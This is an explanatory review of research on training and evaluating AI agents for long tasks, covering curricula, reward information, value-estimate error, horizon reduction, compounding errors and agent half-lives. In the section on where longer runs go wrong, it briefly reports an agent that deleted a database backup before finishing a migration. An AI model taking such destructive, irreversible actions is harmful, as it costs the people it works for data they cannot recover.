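A trainer can make success more common by starting with short tasks. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The researchers linked primary-school arithmetic problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. The model trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 updates at each length. Other copies received the same amount of training only on single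 problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
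| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains, so the model needed more than accurate arithmetic. Each stage of the curriculum also gave the model more successes to learn from in the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 15.6 per cent of chains of four, compared with 6.7 per cent originally. The gains were large in relative terms, but the final model still failed on nine out of ten chains of five.

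Motwani and colleagues use a simplified model to explain the advantage of a curriculum over direct training. When the only reward comes at the end, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the batch size times the success rate. The success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps, so direct training needs an exponentially large batch. With a curriculum, the model masters each step before the next is added. The share of runs that reach the new step then stays at or above the target overall success rate, and the batch only has to be large enough to include some failures at that step. A 50 per cent success rate over 100 steps requires each step to be about 99.3 per cent reliable. At least half of the runs then reach the new step, and about 1 in 144 of those fail there. With direct training at 90 per cent reliability per step, only about 1 run in 37,600 would succeed.

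The theorem assumes that each step has some parameters of its own and that the model does not forget earlier steps. It also assumes a shorter version of the task to start with, which is easy to make for arithmetic chains but not for many long projects.

Rewarding each correct step has the same theoretical advantage as a curriculum. In the model of Motwani and colleagues, an agent rewarded this way gradually learns to perform more of the task, and the required batch size grows only in proportion to the horizon H. However, the trainer must be able to recognise a correct step, which can require expensive labels. A curriculum with outcome rewards does not need these labels if a program can check the answers to its tasks.

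Researchers can instead keep the same tasks but limit how many actions the agent may take. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model to use the websites in WebArena, a test environment that includes an online shop and a discussion forum. Most tasks need about six steps. They trained the model only on successful runs, making every action in those runs more probable.

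With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, often stopping too early even when the test gave it more time. The experiments also included limits of 10 and 20 steps. With a limit of 20, the agent learned slowly and at first came to favour actions such as going back or trying random links, because these also appeared in successful runs. This is the credit assignment problem of REINFORCE, which reinforces the detours in a successful run along with the useful actions. The agent began to recover only after several rounds of training.

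Shen and colleagues then raised the limit during training from 10 to 30 steps. Raising it quickly gave a success rate of 32.3 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent when they raised it by one step per round. The quick schedule also beat the fixed limit of 20 by nearly 3 percentage points with 40 per cent fewer training steps. This test had only 62 tasks, however, so 3 points amount to about two tasks. Larger tests give stronger evidence:

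| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on public websites, an agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 did worse than one with no training. The rising limit was not better on every site. On Amazon, the agent trained with a rising limit succeeded in 48 per cent of tasks, compared with 74 per cent for the agent trained with a limit of 10. On some sites, the rising-limit agent searched elsewhere instead of using the site's own filters.

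### How much information a reward carries

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a language model gets from learning to predict text and from reinforcement learning. When the model predicts text, it can learn from every token, whereas a reward for success or failure carries at most one bit per run, even if the run is a million tokens long. Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

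A run that ends in success or failure provides a full bit of information only when the two outcomes are equally likely. At 1 success in 194 runs, the average is about 0.05 bits per run, so the trainer needs more than 20 runs to get one bit.

A bit of reward can be more useful than a bit of text. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) accepts that k attempts with a pass-or-fail reward give at most k bits, but argues that these bits separate useful features from irrelevant ones, because only the useful features correlate with reward. A model that imitates a written solution also learns details irrelevant to solving the task. The number of bits therefore limits how much reinforcement learning can teach per run, but it doesn't measure how much a model needs to learn. If a pretrained model already has 1,000 possible strategies, about 10 bits are enough to identify the best one.

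In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when it is used. He concludes that further gains will depend mainly on longer and more expensive outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

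The information argument also does not fully explain Ord's scaling estimate. If reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, it would need more computation to reach the same result, but each further tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same gain. For the gains to diminish, efficiency must fall as training proceeds. This could happen if runs become longer during training, because each reward then takes more computation to obtain.

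### New abilities or better odds

If outcome rewards carry so little information, reinforcement learning may only make a pretrained model better at selecting solutions it can already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a 92.5 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the 2 per cent to 90 makes the model far more useful, but raises its pass@128 only from 92.5 per cent to nearly 100.

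In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them as the number of attempts increased. They concluded that the training had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions the original models could already produce.

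Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They reported success on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Motwani and colleagues tested their arithmetic model on chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in its training. At 128 attempts, the model trained with the curriculum still outperformed the original model, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems gave no advantage.

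These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond what the original model achieves in a realistic number of attempts. They do not show that the original model lacked the necessary skills, because a model can usually succeed at each step of a long task and still almost never complete the whole task. A model with 90 per cent reliability at each of 100 steps has only a 0.3 per cent chance of succeeding even once in 128 attempts. If training raises its reliability at each step to 99 per cent, it succeeds in 37 per cent of single attempts. This looks like a new ability when measured on the whole task, but training has only made the model more likely to complete steps it already completed nine times out of ten.

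*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how many rewards policy gradient methods need, though only for simple linear models that generate sequences. If the original model produces a correct sequence with probability p, a form of policy gradient can train it to do so reliably with a number of rewards that grows roughly as 1/p. For sequences that the original model practically never produces, learning from outcome rewards may require a number of rewards that is exponential in the length of the sequence. The paper's methods are close to the best possible in the worst case, so a better update rule could not remove this barrier. Rewarding individual steps can remove it, because the number of rewards needed then depends on how likely the original model is to produce each correct token. A model that almost never completes a long sequence correctly can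 still learn it this way if each correct step is reasonably likely once the earlier steps are right.

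## How value estimates accumulate error, and whether scale corrects it

Estimating the value of each step in a long run lets a trainer avoid giving every action the same noisy credit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning provides these estimates, but it trains each one on the estimate for a later step, so small errors can build up from the goal back to the start of a long task.

### How errors pass back from the goal

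Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, with no discounting. A state k steps from the goal then has a true value of −k. TD learning moves the network's estimate V(k) towards the target

−1 + V(k − 1)

The last step before the goal has an exact target, because the run ends there. Every other target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. A network rarely fits every state perfectly, so suppose each estimate ends up 0.01 above its target. One step from the goal, the estimate is 0.01 too high. Two steps away, the target is already 0.01 too high, so the estimate is 0.02 too high, and the error keeps growing by 0.01 per step until it reaches 10 at 1,000 steps.

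This error does not show up in the training loss, because every estimate is within 0.01 of its target. Random errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3 after 1,000 steps, but a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. One source of bias is Q-learning, a form of TD learning whose target uses the next action with the highest estimated value. Choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that happens to be too high.

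If each step adds an error of 0.01, discounting limits the total to 0.01/(1−γ), which is still 10 points at γ = 0.999. Errors this large can easily reverse the agent's choice if they differ slightly between actions, because a wasted step may lower the return by only a point or two. The agent would still choose correctly if every action's value were too high by the same amount. With a table instead of a network, further training can remove the error, because each entry can match its own target exactly.

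### The combination-lock test

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans et al., 2025) tested whether errors accumulate this way in practice, using a simulated combination lock with H states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the last state. The states have binary labels in a scrambled order, so the network has to memorise all H answers.

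The training data covered the states and actions evenly, so the agent did not need to explore. The experiment compared ordinary Q-learning, which uses an estimate after one step, with a version that adds up the actual rewards of 64 steps before using an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, an error at the goal passes through about 4,096 updates to reach the start in the 1-step version, and about 64 in the 64-step version.

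The 1-step version's success rate fell faster than the 64-step version's as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. Both versions matched their targets about equally well, but the 1-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and more slowly changing targets helped the 1-step version little or not at all. The 64-step version did much better with the default network.

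The test removes the problems of exploration and missing data, so the methods differ mainly in how many estimates they chain. But the 64-step data also make the right action easier to identify, which may explain part of the higher success rate. These data consist of segments with 64 right or 64 wrong actions, so in the first state, the targets for the two actions differ by 64 points instead of 1.

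### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then tested whether more data or larger networks were enough to solve harder tasks. They used four simulated robot tasks based on OGBench, a benchmark in which the agent must reach a given goal state. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves Lights Out puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze.

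The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs, and could not try anything themselves. Scripts generated the runs by moving random cubes, pressing buttons in arbitrary order or walking to random places. To focus on decision-making, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out some test goals that were too unlike the data.

The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. The researchers tested four standard methods:

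- Flow behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses TD learning to estimate the value of the better actions in the data.
- SAC+BC also uses TD learning, and penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions.
- Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates values by classification, without TD targets.

None of them solved all four tasks. Even with a billion transitions, all four scored zero on the eight cubes, and none scored above 19 per cent on either puzzle. On the 20-button puzzle, 19 per cent meant that the agent reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the others.

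The same methods generally did well with only two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recorded behaviour was good enough to learn from. Going from 16 buttons to 20 increases the number of possible light patterns from about 65,000 to about 1 million.

The researchers also trained SAC+BC with networks up to 35 times as large. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. Larger networks did better on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell, and size alone was not enough to master the tasks. Transformers, more value networks, different learning rates and five times as much training did not help consistently either. The researchers also tried differentiating through the target, which turns TD learning's semi-gradient into a true gradient, but that version achieved almost nothing. They acknowledge that a still larger network with a lower learning rate might do better,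 but they lacked the resources to test one.

### Shorter horizons for values and policies

Park and colleagues distinguish two problems with long horizons. The first is that errors accumulate in value estimates. The second is that the policy, which has to choose an action from the current state and a distant goal, can be complicated to learn even with perfect value estimates. In a maze, for example, the right first step depends on the whole layout.

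For the first problem, they used n-step returns, as in the lock. The target adds up n actual rewards before it uses an estimate, so an error passes through one nth as many updates. But the target also depends on what the recorded agent did over those n steps, so a good first action looks worse than it is if the agent acted badly afterward.

They addressed the second problem with a hierarchy of two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal a short way ahead, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. Neither policy has to learn to choose the next action directly from a distant goal.

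The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines the two ideas. The high-level policy learns by imitation to generate states that the recorded agent might reach n steps later, where n is 50 for the cubes and the maze and 25 for the puzzles. At each decision, it generates 32 of these states as possible subgoals. A value network, trained with n-step returns, estimates how useful each subgoal is for reaching the final goal, and SHARSA selects the best. The low-level policy then imitates the recorded agent's actions on the way to such a subgoal. A variant called double SHARSA also generates 32 possible actions and selects the best with a second value network.

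The table shows average success rates, in per cent, at the end of training. The cube and puzzle results use a billion transitions, and the maze results use 10 million.

| Method | Horizon shortened | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| IQL | None | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Contrastive | None | 0 | 19 | 12 | 84 |
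| SAC+BC | None | 0 | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| n-step SAC+BC | Value | 0 | 71 | 36 | 82 |
| Hierarchical cloning | Policy | 27 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| HIQL (hierarchical IQL) | Policy | 22 | 10 | 10 | 67 |
| SHARSA | Both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 65 |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 85 |

On the 20-button puzzle, n-step returns raised the success rate of SAC+BC from 16 to 71 per cent without a larger network. They did not help on the cubes, where only the hierarchical methods had any success. Hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, did slightly better there than SHARSA.

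SHARSA's 21 per cent on the cubes comes almost entirely from one of the five test goals. It scored 36 per cent with 100 million transitions, so ten times as much data made it worse. On the 24-button puzzle, no method reached the fifth test goal. The hierarchy slows the accumulation of errors but doesn't stop it. With n = 50, an error passes through a fiftieth as many updates, but that number still grows with the length of the task.

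### Policies that ignore the goal

Training a policy on distant goals can also make it worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trace this effect to how goals are labelled in the training data. In hindsight relabelling, the trainer takes a recorded action and treats a state the agent reached later as the goal of that action. The policy then learns which action to take for that goal, even if the agent was trying to do something else.

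A distant goal may give little information about the next action. Suppose recorded agents put three cubes into a box in random order. If the goal is the state with one cube in the box, it shows which cube to pick up first, which is about 1.6 bits of information. If the goal is the state with all three cubes in the box, it gives no information about which came first. A policy that imitates the data can then do equally well by ignoring the goal. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, the information a later state gives about an action never increases as the state becomes more distant.

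One experiment tested the effect on nearby goals by giving trained policies a planner that had the right route and supplied one nearby subgoal after another. The test tasks and the distance to each subgoal stayed the same, and only the training goals varied. Policies trained by imitation did much worse when their training goals were more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning got worse by less, and how much less depended on the method. Their value estimates provide another source of information about the goal, but this source also weakens with distance. At γ = 0.99, a wasted step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

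The researchers also measured how much a small change in the goal changed the chosen action. Training on more distant goals made policies respond less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal was nearby. Using unrelated states as goals had a similar effect. But some policies still performed well when training included a few distant goals among mostly nearby ones, so both the mix of goals and the greatest distance matter.

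One remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, first trains a teacher policy only on nearby goals. A second policy then learns to reach distant goals by matching the teacher's actions for subgoals along the way. It also matches how the teacher's actions change when the state changes slightly, so it learns which parts of the state matter. Adding this second kind of matching to an existing method raised the success rate from 40 to 57 per cent with two cubes and from 4 to 30 per cent with three, but it reached only 3 per cent with four. On a nine-button puzzle, it scored 15 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for an ordinary TD method.

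These results suggest that hierarchies may also help because a low-level policy that trains only on nearby subgoals gets goals that are informative about its next action.

### Values without TD targets

Some methods avoid chained estimates. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a network to distinguish states that followed a given action in the same run from states in other runs. At the optimum, the network's score shows how likely the agent is to reach a state after the action, with less weight on later arrivals. The method can therefore compare an action with a goal 500 steps away without chaining estimates through the steps in between.

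In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that this method benefits greatly from deeper networks. They increased the depth from the usual 4 layers to 64, with some tests at 1,024, and used normalisation and shortcut connections between layers to keep training stable. Unlike the agents in the offline study, theirs collected their own data in a simulator. They measured performance by how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal.

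Deeper networks improved this measure two- to fivefold in tasks with a robot arm, more than twentyfold in some long mazes and more than fiftyfold in tasks with a humanoid. The largest gains started from almost complete failure, since a fiftyfold gain is possible only if the shallow network spent at most 20 of the 1,000 steps near the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright to it. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in its way. Adding layers also worked better than widening them. In three tasks, 8-layer networks with 256 units per layer outperformed 4-layer networks with up to 2,048.

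The deeper version beat the other methods on 8 of 10 tasks. But Park and colleagues found that contrastive learning did poorly on the cube and puzzle tasks, so removing TD targets is not always enough. They tested it with four-layer networks, and much deeper ones might do better.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, point to a weakness in the contrastive objective itself. It spreads states evenly across the network's internal map and can push similar states apart, which makes it harder to judge long distances. They instead adapt survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating the time until an event. For each future step t, the network predicts the hazard h(t), the probability that the agent reaches the goal at that step if it has not reached it earlier. The probability that the agent has still not arrived after step t is

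S(t) = (1 − h(0))(1 − h(1)) ⋯ (1 − h(t))

Suppose the hazard, the chance that an agent still on its way reaches the goal at the next step, is always 1 per cent. The agent then has a 37 per cent chance of not having arrived after 100 steps. It loses a point for every step before it arrives, so the value of an action is minus the discounted sum, over all steps, of the probability that the agent has not yet arrived. The training data are recorded arrival times. A run that ends before the agent reaches the goal still gives a lower bound on the arrival time.

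An agent that only minimises its arrival time may be unable to stop. The humanoid learned to reach its target in every run, but it lunged at full speed and fell on arrival. It learned to slow down after the researchers counted an arrival only if it stayed at the goal for up to 32 consecutive steps.

Survival learning with 32 layers clearly outperformed contrastive learning with up to 64 layers on 7 of 12 tasks. The tests of longer horizons used the maze with the longest routes, enlarged to two and four times its size. A simulated four-legged robot needs about 200 steps to cross a standard maze, so at the same speed it would need about 800 to cross the largest version. After training on a billion transitions, contrastive learning succeeded in fewer than 30 per cent of runs in the largest maze, while survival learning succeeded in more than 80 per cent.

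All the methods in these studies train their networks by gradient descent, whether they succeed or fail on long tasks. The failures therefore suggest a limit of particular objectives, most clearly 1-step TD learning, rather than gradient descent itself. More data and larger networks did not correct the errors of 1-step TD at the scales researchers tested, but changing the target often helped without a larger network. Park and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Zhang, Ji and Du, in which the number of episodes needed to learn barely depends on the horizon, as a reason to doubt that the problem is fundamental.

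This evidence comes from simulated control tasks with clearly defined goals and either plentiful recorded data or repeated attempts, so it doesn't show that the same remedies would work without these advantages. Even in simulation, a better objective cannot make up for missing experience. In one of the 12 tasks, a robot arm has to push a cube. The survival-learning agent seldom touched the cube while exploring, so it had little to learn from, and contrastive learning did better.

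## How errors compound in language-model agents

Even a well-trained agent can fail on a long task, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who advocates a different architecture, used this point in slides for a 2023 debate at New York University to argue that language models that generate text one token at a time are doomed. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all t steps are right is p^t, which tends to zero as t grows for any p below 1. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, an agent completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts.

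Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. Setting p^t equal to a required success rate s gives the number of steps the agent can complete at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
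| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point to a score on short tasks, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore appear to slow on short-task benchmarks while the length of task that models can complete still grows exponentially. The table also shows that an agent that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only 10 if it must succeed 99 per cent of the time.

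LeCun's conclusion is about a fixed model on ever longer tasks, whereas Sinha and colleagues ask what happens as models improve. The formula gives no maximum task length that holds for all models. It assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and an agent that never repairs a mistake.

### Mistakes an agent can repair

An agent that fixes its own mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but immediately fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps contain a lasting mistake. It then has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps without a lasting mistake, compared with 69 steps if it fixed none.

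An agent also does better if it can repair a mistake some steps later. If it has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10 per cent chance of getting back on track at each later step, it spends 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent, of its time on track in the long run. Its chance of being on track at the end is then about 91 per cent whether the task has 100 steps or a million.

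In this example, the on-track and off-track states form one recurring set of the Markov decision process, so the agent can always return to being on track. Under the p^t argument, by contrast, the agent can never recover from a mistake. Which description fits depends on the task as well as the agent. For example, a programming agent can usually restore a file it has damaged, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

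### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed, in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. A good driver rarely drives near the edge of the road, so a car trained on that driver's actions has few examples of how to steer there. If the car drifts toward the edge, it may therefore drift further.

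Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the loss of a policy trained to imitate an expert can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.0001 at each step in the states the expert visits. If it recovers at once, it makes 0.01 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 0.1 in 1,000. If its first mistake makes every later action wrong, the averages are about 0.5 and 48, so a task ten times as long has almost a hundred times as many mistakes.

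Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train over several rounds in which the learner acts. The training data then include the states the learner's mistakes lead to, and the expert can show how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning also trains on the agent's own runs, so it can reward recovery if some runs recover.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) later showed that copying does not always cause quadratic growth. For policies trained with the logarithmic loss, the kind of loss language models use to predict text, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon if three conditions hold. The total reward of a run must stay within a fixed range, the class of possible policies must contain the expert's policy, and that class must not become more complex as runs get longer. A single network that chooses the action at every step can meet the last condition.

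The older bound assumes a fixed error rate per step. But a demonstration of 1,000 steps contains ten times as many examples as one of 100, so a policy that uses the same parameters at every step can reach a lower error rate from the same number of demonstrations. This matches the earlier results on sample complexity, which also count whole runs. The guarantee weakens if an agent learns only from short demonstrations and then faces a much longer task.

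### A test with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether error rates stay constant in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they supplied one word, and the model looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own.

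The researchers tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones already had the knowledge the task required.

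As the turns went on, models became less accurate at adding the new number to their previous total. An addition counted as correct even if the previous total was wrong, so carrying old mistakes forward does not explain the decline. Keeping track of a changing state made the task harder, since models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did not have to keep a total.

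To test whether accuracy fell because of earlier mistakes or only because the conversation became longer, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than at the start even with no errors in the history, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

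Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, became less accurate when it contained errors. Because one mistake raised the chance of another, the independence assumption in p^t was too optimistic for these models.

### The effect of reasoning first

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the software did, may have reduced those turns' influence. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so the models could avoid building on a wrong total.

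Other remedies worked less well:

- Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step because of a prompt still made more errors after a history with errors.
- Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers brought only a small gain.
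- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works when the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is not true of many real tasks.

Another experiment asked how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. These were the results for leading models of 2025 that reasoned first:

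| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Under the p^t formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent per step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about 99.8 per cent. Because a model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one at a time, the researchers repeated the test with small matrices to multiply in sequence. Reasoning again greatly increased the number of steps models could complete.

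These results refute the idea that generating text token by token limits a model to short tasks. A reasoning model produces more tokens per answer than a model that replies directly, and the extra tokens made each answer more accurate. If every token carried the same risk of a fatal error, the extra tokens would have made the model less reliable. However, the test has a fixed plan, requires no exact feedback, and lets the model recompute everything from the words in its context. Sinha and colleagues say that better performance on the test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

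### Where longer runs go wrong

Different failures become important when agents have to make their own plans. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models in more than 3,100 runs on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

The researchers defined a task's horizon as the minimum number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an inefficient agent that tries one action 50 times does not turn it into a 50-step task. They then lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no solution could skip, such as extra permission checks, or by combining several tasks into one.

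Longer tasks changed how agents failed as well as how often. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint in the instructions, became the most common problems. For example, one agent migrating a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. A run could fail for several reasons at once, since an agent that forgets a constraint may then plan badly.

A language model assigned the causes, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on 40 runs. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. The dominance of these failures supports work on both, but larger models might still reduce them.

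Some agents also get stuck repeating their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20 per cent of those on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. In one shopping task, an agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers based these estimates on descriptions of the failures and did not run an experiment that changed the agents' histories.

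*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes similar loops. In one study it covers, web agents succeeded on 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks but on fewer than 10 per cent when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The agents mainly lost track of the objective and repeated unproductive actions, even though the information they needed was still in their context. In another study, programming agents reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had failed.

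Agents can recover from errors, but not reliably. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered from them. A good average can therefore hide a few disastrous runs. These failures had no clear connection with the context window filling up.

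An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. A failed software test provides such feedback, but a wrong assumption in a report may produce no error message. The repair rate in the earlier example therefore depends partly on the environment, and an agent that recovers well in programming may recover badly elsewhere.

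### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so it is hard to apply p^t to them directly. Toby Ord proposed a version that uses time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in skilled-human working time, AI agents can complete. His model gives each agent a constant hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time if it has not failed already. The success rate then falls exponentially:

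S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks.

Under the model, an agent's 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

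A constant hazard rate fits the human results less well. People in METR's data succeeded on about 50 per cent of tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would reduce this to about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. People might be better than agents at correcting mistakes, or the data might combine people of different ability.

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task. The logarithm of the success rate falls in proportion to t^k, so the hazard is constant if k = 1, declines if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a k of 0.37.

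This difference matters most far from the 50 per cent horizon:

| Task length | Success with constant hazard | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, the 99 per cent horizon is about 52 seconds with a constant hazard and about 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore considers agents' 99 per cent horizons deeply uncertain.

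### Why a declining hazard may be an illusion

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard appear to decline. If an agent's hazard is 5 per cent per minute on half of all tasks and 0.5 per cent on the other half, the average starts at 2.75 per cent. After an hour, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so most of those still in progress are easy. The average has fallen to about 0.8 per cent, although the agent has not become more reliable during any task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

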